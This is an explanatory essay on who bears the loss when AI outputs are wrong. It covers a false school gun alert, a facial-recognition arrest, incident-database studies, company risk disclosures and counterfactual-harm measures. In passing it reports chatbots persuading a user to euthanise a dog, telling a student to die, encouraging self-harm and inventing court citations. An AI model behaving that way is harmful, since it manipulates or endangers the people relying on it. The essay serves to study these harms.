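# Who Bears the Harm When an AI Output Is Wrong

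## What happens between a wrong AI output and the person it harms?

Organisations use AI systems to score loan applicants, read medical scans, match faces, search camera footage for weapons and draft replies to patients. Some of the outputs are wrong, meaning that a score, label, recommendation or text is false or leads to the wrong decision in the case at hand. A wrong output does no harm by itself. A person or another program has to read it, someone has to act on it, and the action has to have effects that cause somebody a loss. The organisation that chose the system is near the start of this chain. The person who bears the loss is often at the far end, had no say in the choice, and may not know that an AI system was involved.

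### From output to loss

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, police arrived nineteen minutes after a false gun alert. The school district uses Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for objects that look like guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software issued an alert at 7:04 pm on October 20, 2025, and safety staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert by 7:06. Under the district's procedure, that should have ended the matter. But at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local police precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23 to deal with "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police drew their guns on a student who had been holding a bag of chips.

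The reviewers caught the error, but it still got through because the alert had gone out by more than one route. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported that fifteen people received it, citing findings by the state's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed the link and enlarged the image. Investigators thought anyone doing this on a phone could miss the cancellation, and the principal noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had called for police, so the district was relying on human review to stop nearly all of them. The copies it sent to other staff "for awareness purposes" had no such safeguard. A month later, the student was in therapy and avoiding the benches where police had apprehended him.

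Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, went to jail over an output that, unlike the one at Kenwood, may have been correct. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photo on a bank theft suspect's fake ID through facial recognition software, which returned one of Lipps's social media pictures as a possible lead, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Detectives in neighbouring Fargo then "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had submitted the banks' surveillance photos too, according to their chief, quoted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A fake ID can carry a stranger's photo, so the match was evidence of whose picture was on the card, but the detectives treated it as evidence of who had been in the bank.

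Several people could have stopped this error. West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but charged nobody because they lacked evidence. The lawsuit alleges that Lipps differed from the woman on the footage in build, facial features and tattoos, and bank records put her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. According to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), Fargo's chief said that nobody told his department when the county jail booked Lipps, and that it could have resolved the matter sooner had it known. The jail released her on Christmas Eve 2025, after more than five months in custody. Some of that time was for alleged probation violations in Tennessee from an unrelated matter, which makes it harder to say how much of her detention resulted from the match. She says that by the time of her release she had lost her home, her car and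 her belongings. Fargo denies her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss her $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

Errors are easiest to catch when somebody reads the output, and human readers catch many of them. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider health care, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Results for drafted messages are less reassuring. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous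 drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study was a small simulation with no real patients.

Readers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, against 0.69 in the ones they discarded. Clinicians threw out drafts that had the wrong patient's name or data, or that plainly failed to answer the question. A few subtle clinical errors, such as failing to escalate a patient's care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. That difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages out of 132, so it is only weak evidence. It is consistent with the point in *For the record* that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice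 something absent.

When a program acts on the output, no person checks it first. If a lender's software declines everyone below a cutoff, the first person to see the result may be the applicant opening the letter. Any correction then has to start with the applicant, who knows the least about how the decision was made.

### Who stands where

The provider builds or supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes much the same distinction. It defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The decision-maker is the person or organisation that acts on the output, usually the deployer or someone who works for it. The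 decision subject is the person the decision is about, and a third party is anyone else who is harmed. A harm-bearer is anyone who bears a loss, whatever their role.

At Kenwood, Omnilert was the provider and the school district was the deployer. The principal and the police officers were decision-makers, and the student was the decision subject. The third parties include one of the student's relatives, who, The Banner reported, cannot talk about the incident without crying.

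One person or organisation can hold several of these roles:

- A bank that writes its own credit model and lends on it is both provider and deployer.
- A dermatologist who owns her practice and reads images with bought-in software is both deployer and decision-maker.
- A man who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and takes it, is decision-maker and decision subject at once.
- A lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases is a decision-maker, and becomes a harm-bearer when the judge fines him.

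A person who asks an AI about medicine he takes has a strong reason to check the answer, because a mistake could harm him. A bank that uses AI to score applicants has less reason to check, because much of the harm from a wrong score falls on the applicant.

Deployers and the people who work for them can also have different priorities. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), which covers fields including medicine, law and journalism, participants worried that AI tools would miss context or bring bias into decisions about patients and clients. Their employers also had to consider cost and efficiency. A clinician may see the danger to a patient and still have little say over whether the hospital buys the tool.

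The roles are less clear-cut than their definitions suggest. If the bank pays a contractor to build its credit model, the AI Act can treat the bank as a provider, but *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that determining how much control over outsourced work triggers that status takes careful analysis. "Provider" may also cover several firms. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) separate the companies that supply computing power, data, models and intermediate services from the one that faces the user. An update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge. The deployer can then blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the deployer's integration, while the injured person goes from one support channel to the next. Hopkins and colleagues reason from how such markets are organised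 and do not measure how often this happens.

### Wrong outputs and harmful ones

Many wrong outputs harm nobody. Suppose a lender lends at one interest rate to everyone who scores above 600, and its system gives an applicant 640 when the correct score is 690. The applicant gets the same loan on the same terms either way. Other errors are harmless because a reader catches them or because the stakes are low. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that an incorrect output may do little harm in a routine information task and far more in a medical, financial or legal decision.

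People seem to judge errors by their possible consequences without being prompted. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked participants to rate an AI system that looks for people near railway tracks. On average, they gave perfect detection 95.8 and a system that missed people 71.5. When the missed person was on the track right in front of the train, the rating fell to 44.8. A plain error count would have scored these misses the same.

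The severity of an error therefore has to be considered alongside its frequency. *AI Mismatches* (2025) plots the two in a matrix meant for use before anyone builds the system. Rare but severe errors may be acceptable, as may common but mild ones, but errors that are both common and severe make the whole idea harmful. The AI Act's definition of risk, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also combines the probability of harm with its severity. Neither specifies whose view of severity counts. *AI Mismatches* leaves that for the "relevant stakeholders" to discuss, and the answer may depend a good deal on whether an applicant or a patient takes part.

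Accurate outputs can do harm too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical centre that wants to reduce over-treatment among patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves palliative radiotherapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour is growing, and it predicts well because patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited and gives it to those who would not.

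Patients who go without treatment then do worse than before, as the model predicted. The model appears to distinguish short survivors from long ones as well as it did before, or better, so a hospital that monitored only predictive performance would conclude that nothing was wrong. Comparing the patients' outcomes with the baseline, meaning what would have happened to the same patients without the output, exposes the damage. The example is hypothetical, though van Amsterdam and colleagues built it on realistic medical assumptions. Their proof covers a simplified setting, with a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one.

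### Wrong refusals, wrong approvals and who pays

A yes-or-no decision can wrongly deny something to a person who should have received it, or grant it to a person who should not have. Economists call the standard model of these errors the screening problem and credit it to Sah and Stiglitz. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the model to groups of AI systems, assigning one loss to accepting a bad proposal and another to rejecting a good one. This improves on a single error rate, but each type of error still has only one loss value, which doesn't show who bears the loss.

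An analysis of AI errors can count one party's losses and omit another's without readers noticing. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) assigns values to the results of a medical decision: 2 for correctly finding a condition, −10 for missing it, and only a small negative number for a false alarm. It justifies the small number by saying that false alarms cost "the facility or clinician" little on average. It mentions unnecessary exploratory surgery as a possible cause of a malpractice suit, but its stated reason leaves out the harm to the patient who has the surgery.

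An invented example, with illustrative figures, shows how the harm from wrong decisions is split between a lender and its applicants. The lender uses an AI score to decide on 1,000 loan applications. It approves 600 applicants, 30 of whom default. It refuses 400 applicants, 100 of whom would have repaid. Each wrong approval costs the lender $4,000 in unrecovered money and the borrower $2,000 in fees and damaged credit. Each wrong refusal costs the lender $600 in lost profit and the applicant $3,000, perhaps because the only other loan on offer is much more expensive.

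| Error | Cases | Lender's loss | Borrowers' or applicants' loss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong approval | 30 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Wrong refusal | 100 | $60,000 | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Both | 130 | $180,000 | $360,000 | $540,000 |

The lender bears $180,000 of the $540,000, or one third. Applicants who should have had a loan and did not get one bear $300,000, more than everyone else put together. (The table leaves out third parties, such as a borrower's family. It also treats every default as a wrong approval, although a lender can make a sensible loan and lose the money to bad luck.)

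None of this shows in the accuracy figure. The lender decided 870 of 1,000 cases correctly, so its system is 87% accurate. A second system that swapped the two kinds of mistake on the same applicants, making 100 wrong approvals and 30 wrong refusals, would also be 87% accurate. The loss to borrowers and applicants as a group would fall by $70,000, to $290,000, but the lender's loss would rise to $418,000. The lender would much prefer the original system, which is not unreasonable, because the total loss is higher under the second, at $708,000.

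The same costs also determine where the lender sets its cutoff. Let p be the chance that an applicant defaults. Approving the applicant costs the lender $4,000 × p on average, and refusing costs it $600 × (1 − p), so refusing is cheaper for the lender once p passes about 13%. When the losses on both sides are counted, the amounts become $6,000 × p and $3,600 × (1 − p), and refusing is cheaper only above 37.5%. Even if the score is perfectly accurate, a lender that considers only its own losses will refuse an applicant with a 20% chance of default, causing an expected loss of $2,880 to avoid one of $1,200.

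A firm that calculates its costs in the usual way has no obvious reason to notice applicants' losses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* divides the risk of using AI into reliability, compliance and reputation, all costs to the firm. A refused applicant's $3,000 loss would count only if it led to a penalty or bad publicity. This makes it hard to justify testing that would mainly protect applicants. Even the lender's own $180,000 loss is only partly visible in its books. They show the $120,000 from defaults, but not the $60,000 in profit it would have made from 100 people who would have repaid but were refused loans.

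## Who has been harmed in recorded AI incidents?

Most research on AI failures draws on three public collections of incidents. Members of the public send press articles to two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and editors review the submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the third, which finds incidents in clusters of news articles, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor.

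Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely organisations use AI, and how often each use does harm. The share of incidents that harmed a particular group has the same weakness. Because it describes only the incidents collected, it is a poor guide to how likely a given error is to hurt a given kind of person.

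### Users and everyone else

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They read each incident's description and the database's list of alleged victims, then tagged the incident with one or more of eight harmed groups. The public was tagged most often, in 39% of incidents, followed by users (35%) and vulnerable people (34%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because one incident can harm several groups.

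Richards and colleagues use "the public" to mean people harmed while doing ordinary civic things they cannot opt out of, such as walking down the street, applying to a government office or visiting a hospital, as well as victims of scams. "Vulnerable" covers people harmed because of a protected characteristic, and also the poor and the elderly. A child harmed at school is both vulnerable and a member of the public, so the Kenwood student presumably counts as both. The vulnerable group is itself mixed. In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) drew on 5,300 incident reports and found that harms vary with age, race, gender and political identity.

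A job applicant counts as a "participant", someone who meets an AI system only because they are doing something else, while a patient counts as public, even though both are decision subjects. A wrongly refused borrower would probably be a participant too. So none of the three headline percentages is the share of incidents that harmed decision subjects.

Who is harmed also depends on who runs the system. Where a large technology company had both built and deployed it, 76% of incidents harmed users. Many of these concerned what social media platforms showed people, and 41 were Tesla crashes. Where one known organisation had built the system and another had used it, 37% of incidents involved government bodies harming the public. A third of those involved police. In one, a Chicago man spent nearly a year in custody in a murder case that used audio from ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire by sound.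 Prosecutors then dropped the case for insufficient evidence. Richards and colleagues warn that a small team of database editors submitted many of the reports about police, so the editors' interests may explain some of the pattern.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, all involving systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. They then separated harmed parties who "directly and intentionally" interacted with the system from those who did not. The first group includes individual users, organisations using the system, and its developers and deployers, while the second includes outside individuals and organisations, communities,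 and society at large.

Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the AI. Harms to autonomy, the most common category, fell on outside individuals or organisations in all but one case, and political and economic harms fell on society in all but one. Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI can benefit at relatively little risk, while most of the harm falls on people who did not choose to use it.

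Two of their coding rules call for some caution in reading the results. When a report did not make clear whether harm had happened, the coders assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, and they coded it as though the advice had been wrong and she had suffered badly. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the party affected. That rule favours "society" over a single user. It applied only to incidents with several harms, so it probably did not create the result, but it does bias the coding in the same direction.

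*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the study used language models to sort 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, and found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting directly with the system and that most of the harm was not malicious.

### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. Malicious use was the most common failure in their data, contributing to 198 of the 499 incidents. Much of it involved deepfakes, such as cloned voices used to defraud companies, fabricated footage of politicians, and sexual images of people who did not know the images existed. In these cases the user is doing the harm, so the victim is nearly always someone else. A study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues (2024), which Li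 and colleagues also cite, similarly found that most harms fell on people other than the user.

I expect this explains a lot of the gap, but given the figures from Richards and colleagues, I doubt it explains all of it.

Their 962 incidents also cover many kinds of AI, yet only 35% harmed users. If older kinds of AI mostly hurt the person interacting with them, the percentage should be higher in a mixed collection. The many deepfakes in the database by 2025 explain some of the shortfall.

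The rest of the disagreement may depend on what counts as interacting with a system. For example, a woman might fill in an online job application that software then ranks. Richards and colleagues would call her a participant, and under the "directly and intentionally" test she may not count as interacting, particularly if she never knew about the software. A looser test would count her among the people using the system. Much of the harm from scoring systems could therefore be classified either way, depending on the definition. Coding the same set of incidents under both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions themselves.

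The bigger problem for a reader concerned with mistakes is that all of these collections include a great deal of deliberate harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) breaks down the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which sorts incidents by category, as of June 2026. The largest category was malicious actors, with 567 incidents, compared with 314 for system failures and limitations, 243 for discrimination and toxic content, and 196 for misinformation. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three of the main collections into 9,001 incidents and found a similar proportion of deliberate harm.

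| Source | Incidents | Malicious use | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Li and colleagues (generative AI only) | 499 | 198 | 40% |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,498 | 567 | 38% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 | 3,828 | 43% |

In roughly two fifths of recorded incidents, somebody meant to do harm, although the categories do not match exactly. These cases have little bearing on who suffers when a credit score or a scan reading is wrong.

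The pattern Li and colleagues found among mistakes looks quite different. Hallucination, in which a system presents false or inaccurate claims as fact, contributed to 56 incidents and was the most frequent failure behind harm to people who did interact with the system. Invented court citations are the typical example. The coders usually recorded two failures in these cases, because the system had made up the citations and the person filing them had not checked them.

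Hallucination is the leading cause of harm among harmed users, but this does not mean that most hallucinations harm users. An invented citation can also force the other side in the case to spend time and money, and a chatbot can make up an accusation against a stranger. Li and colleagues have published their coded dataset, so anyone can count how the 56 cases divide.

Their data also leave out most of the systems that organisations use to decide about other people, such as conventional credit models and facial recognition, because these do not generate new content. The user of such a system is the bank or the police force, but a mistake is likely to hurt the person being assessed, and the studies differ on what to call that person. A mistaken chatbot answer may well hurt the person who asked for it. The finding that generative AI mostly harms non-users is therefore weak evidence about who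 is harmed by mistakes.

### What companies tell their investors

Incident databases rely on outsiders to notice harm. Companies may know more, and those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, must describe their material risks in public filings and can be liable for misstatements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities.

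Under this standard, called financial materiality, harm to an outsider matters to the extent that it could cost the company money. Impact materiality is broader and covers harm to the people a company's activities affect, even if the company never pays for it. Double materiality requires companies to report on both.

Defenders of the financial standard argue that the two standards converge over time, because harming others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. In the invented example of the lender, wrongly refused applicants lost $300,000. That loss would concern investors if the applicants could make the lender pay, or if enough of them took their business elsewhere. If they borrowed at a worse rate and never learned of the error, their loss would count only under impact materiality.

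Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether harms appear in company filings. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. Language models assigned each incident and each passage about AI risk to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or false information. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the researchers could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next periodic report.

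In 950 cases, or 50%, the company had not disclosed the risk type either before or after the incident. In 845 it had disclosed it both before and after, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only beforehand, having dropped it for reasons unrelated to the incident. The researchers describe the 950 as never disclosed, which is slightly too strong, since a company that added the risk two years later would still be among them.

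The share of undisclosed cases rises with the size of the group harmed. It was 41% for incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% for groups of people and 78% for society. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because identifiable victims can complain or sue, whereas nobody in particular has a claim when the public at large is harmed. The type of risk matters at least as much. Among incidents involving disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, or concentration of power, 98% went undisclosed, and the share was close to 100% whoever was harmed.

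Companies disclosed the risk of AI mistakes more often than average. The study groups inaccurate information and unreliable performance with security weaknesses as "system failures", and companies had not disclosed this type of risk in 33% of these incidents. That share fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. In discrimination incidents, companies had not disclosed the risk more than half the time. For example, researchers found in 2020 that speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. None of the five companies' filings named unequal performance as a risk before or after the finding.

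Across all types of harm, the undisclosed share dropped from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies seem to have added AI risks to their reports because of the sudden public attention to AI, not because they learned from their own failures. Of the 972 recorded cases in which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% came within twelve months after an incident of the same type at that company.

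Much of the new wording is also very general. Before Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned that its AI efforts "may give rise to risks related to harmful content". That warning was enough for the incident to count as disclosed. Two language models reviewed 94 of the matches, and each classified 89 of them as cases where the company's wording described the kind of harm involved. But nearly half of the matches rested on a broad statement about the company's AI or on a passage about a different system.

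A company can also disclose a risk without acknowledging who bears it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for 365 of the 951 incidents with some disclosure, the relevant passages named only the company itself as harmed, through liability, fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. The proportion was higher for incidents involving the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, at 245 of 383. Microsoft's 2018 annual report, for example, warned that flawed algorithms and biased data could undermine the decisions its AI produced, "subjecting us to competitive harm, legal liability, and brand or reputational harm", but did not include harm to the people affected by those decisions in that list.

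Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents in which they provided the AI system, but for only 24% of those in which they only deployed it. The lower figure is directly relevant to banks and hospitals that buy their AI from other companies. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI.

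The 50% figure depends on how strictly one matches risks to incidents. With seven broad categories instead of the 24 types, 42% remain undisclosed, and if a mention of any AI harm is enough, the figure falls to 26%. Requiring wording specific to the incident would raise it above 50%. The sample is also narrow. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and 6,771 of the original 9,001 involved no SEC-registered company. The study excludes school districts and police departments, like those in the Kenwood and Fargo cases. But malicious use makes up only 8% of the matched incidents, so this study includes less deliberate harm than the others.

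These findings don't show that the companies broke the law. SEC filings exist to protect investors, and one bad output is unlikely to matter to someone valuing a company the size of Alphabet. Allmendinger and colleagues also could not observe what incidents cost the companies, so an undisclosed harm may have cost a company nothing, or the company may have paid for it without disclosing it. Still, their results suggest that reporting for investors will not, by itself, cover harms to everyone else. They favour double materiality, or fines from public authorities that would give investors a reason to care about such harms.

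### Harm that never becomes an incident

All of these studies start from incidents that somebody reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe what must happen before an incident is recorded. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise that AI caused it. A record must survive and reach a person willing to report it. The report must then be picked up by a database and judged to fit the definition of an incident. If half the cases that reached each of these six steps got through it, fewer than 2 in 100 would be recorded.

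AI incidents are far more likely to be recorded when the harm is sudden and dramatic and the person harmed speaks English and can speak up. Newspapers want stories like the Kenwood case, in which police drew guns on a teenager, and the Fargo case, in which a grandmother spent months in jail. This is partly why both cases can be described in such detail.

Wrong refusals are unlikely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where people do not speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the harm. Such harm may also go unrecorded in an English-speaking country, because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved or that a correct score would have got her the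 loan.

Companies seldom report incidents themselves. In the filings study, they reported 33 of 1,901, fewer than 2%. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found that AI developers and users report too little. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the reports go to the authorities, which have no duty to publish them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act's definition of "serious" also excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

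Even recorded incidents can be hard to interpret. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and for 112 of them the available reporting had too little detail for the coders to assign one of the study's main harm categories. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently because they have incomplete information.

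Entries also differ in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The twelve for 2025 ranged from individual cases to reports about a company's users in general, and together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose at least five-thousandfold. The OECD's monitor can instead overcount events, because articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may become separate incidents.

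A percentage of incidents gives each entry the same weight, whether it involves one person or thousands. The invented lender's 100 wrongly refused applicants would most likely not appear in the database. If a journalist or a court uncovered them, all 100 could be entered as a single incident, with the same weight as one Tesla crash.

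## When does a wrong output count as harming a particular person?

Counting the people harmed in an incident requires a test for whether the wrong output harmed each of them. A false score doesn't establish harm by itself, since some applicants would get the same loan on the same terms with a correct one. Nor does a bad outcome, since a patient who dies after a tool misreads her scan might also have died if the tool had read it correctly.

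The most widely accepted test is what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Under this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and the counterfactual harm is how much better off she would have been.

### The formula

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Once the outcome is known, the harm of an action is:

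$$h(a,x,y;M)=\sum_{y'}P(Y_{\bar a}=y'\mid a,x,y;M)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y')-U(a,x,y)\}$$

- *a* is the action taken, such as relying on the tool's reading of a scan, and *ā* is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
- *x* is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action could not change, such as the patient's age.
- *y* is the outcome that occurred, and *y′* is an outcome that might have occurred under the default action.
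- *Y* with the subscript *ā* is the outcome the same person would have had under the default action. *P* is the probability that this outcome would have been *y′*, given what did happen.
- *M* is a causal model, a set of equations for how actions and background conditions produce outcomes. It supplies the probabilities.
- *U* is how good a result is for the person affected, judged by that person's own preferences.
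- "max{0, …}" counts a difference only when the person would have done better under the default action, so possible gains do not cancel possible losses.

(The sum runs over every possible *y′*. The paper uses an integral, which also covers continuous outcomes.) Averaging *h* over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm before acting. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the average improvement over the default action. Two options can therefore have the same average result but very different expected harm.

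One example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% also survive. The gentle treatment harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died untreated. The risky one kills some people who would have recovered without it. If the allergy is unrelated to natural recovery, these people make up half of the 20%, or one patient in ten.

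These treatments look the same in survival records. Richens and colleagues call a measure "factual" if it depends only on the action, the context and the outcome, and they argue that no factual measure can capture harm. Counting a death after the risky treatment as worse than a death after the gentle one works here only because someone already knows which treatment kills people.

Their proof shows that no such fix works in every situation. It constructs two situations in which each action has the same outcome statistics in both, but different people suffer the bad outcomes. One action is more harmful than another in the first situation and less harmful in the second. A factual measure has to rank the two actions the same way in both, so in at least one it will allow the more harmful action even though the alternative is just as good on average. The result applies when there are at least two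 alternatives to the default action and the person's preferences depend enough on the outcome. The proof doesn't establish how often a real system would run into such a situation.

Avoiding risk is no substitute for avoiding harm. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an uncertain return, and an AI assistant can add a guaranteed $10 to it. An assistant that penalises variability never chooses to add the $10, however strong the penalty. Instead, it scales her investment up or down, or cancels it, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them.

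Richens and colleagues also tried the formula on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to randomised trials, that predicts how much symptoms improve at each daily dose, and they measured harm against taking no drug. The dose with the best average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. When they subtracted 100 times the expected harm from the average improvement, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting 0.2% less improvement than at 19.3 mg halved the harm, and accepting 2% less cut it by 90%.

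In this experiment, a patient is harmed if their symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug. Side effects are not counted. No trial can show how a patient who took the drug would have done without it, so that outcome is estimated using the model. The model assumes that the same random influences act on a patient whatever the dose, and the 90% figure is only as reliable as that assumption.

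### A better tool that harms 25 people

The same problem arises when a hospital replaces a human process with a more accurate one. Suppose 1,000 patients have a condition that needs diagnosing. Doctors working alone would miss it in 80 patients, and an AI tool misses it in 60, including 35 that the doctors would also miss.

| | Tool finds it | Tool misses it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors find it | 895 | 25 | 920 |
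| Doctors miss it | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

If the hospital switches to the tool, 45 of every 1,000 patients get a diagnosis they would not have had, and 25 lose one they would have had. The net gain of 20 patients diagnosed is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't help the 25, who are worse off than under the old process.

A hospital that knows only the two totals, 80 patients the doctors would miss and 60 the tool misses, cannot work out the 25. If the tool misses only patients whom the doctors would also have missed, it harms nobody and rescues 20. If the tool and the doctors never miss the same patient, it harms 60 and rescues 80. Both possibilities, and everything between them, fit the totals.

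Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that this gap is general. Outside a few special cases, even a perfect experiment with unlimited data can only put limits on the fraction of people a change makes worse off, because nobody experiences both options. For a yes-or-no outcome with no other information, the lower limit is the drop in the success rate, or zero if the rate did not drop. The upper limit is the old success rate or the new failure rate, whichever is lower. Here the success rate rose from 92% to 94%, leaving a 6% failure rate, so the change made between 0 and 60 people worse off.

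The true number is unlikely to be at either end. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) shows that such limits are reached only under extreme conditions. If the tool's misses were unrelated to the doctors', about five patients would be missed by both, and the tool would harm about 55. Some scans are probably hard for everyone, which would increase the overlap and reduce the number of patients harmed.

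Knowing more about the patients narrows the range. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 have an unusual form of the condition, and that doctors miss 45 of these while the tool misses 20. The tool can harm at most 5 people in this group, because the doctors would have found only 5. Among the other 950, doctors miss 35 and the tool misses 40, so it harms between 5 and 40. The range for all 1,000 patients shrinks from 0–60 to 5–45.

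Diagnoses can be compared more directly than drug treatments, because a doctor and a tool can read the same scan, while a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. If the hospital records the doctor's answer before showing the tool's, it can compare each patient's diagnosis with and without the tool. Replaying past decisions after an error is found can provide a similar comparison. These comparisons show whose diagnosis changed, but not how the change affected their health.

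The total can also hide harms that are offset by benefits. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the direct effect of a treatment from its effect through an intermediate step, such as a drug's toxicity. In its example, each path harms half of the people, but the other path offsets that harm, so nobody is worse off overall. A hospital tool might read some scans worse than the doctors did but free up enough of their time to catch the errors at follow-up. If the hospital later cut follow-up appointments, the uncaught errors would harm patients.

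### Capping the harm in advance

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tried to limit the number of people in the position of the 25. They studied systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set, and require the expert to choose from it. Removing wrong answers makes the choice easier, but if the list omits the right answer, an expert who would have been correct alone will be wrong.

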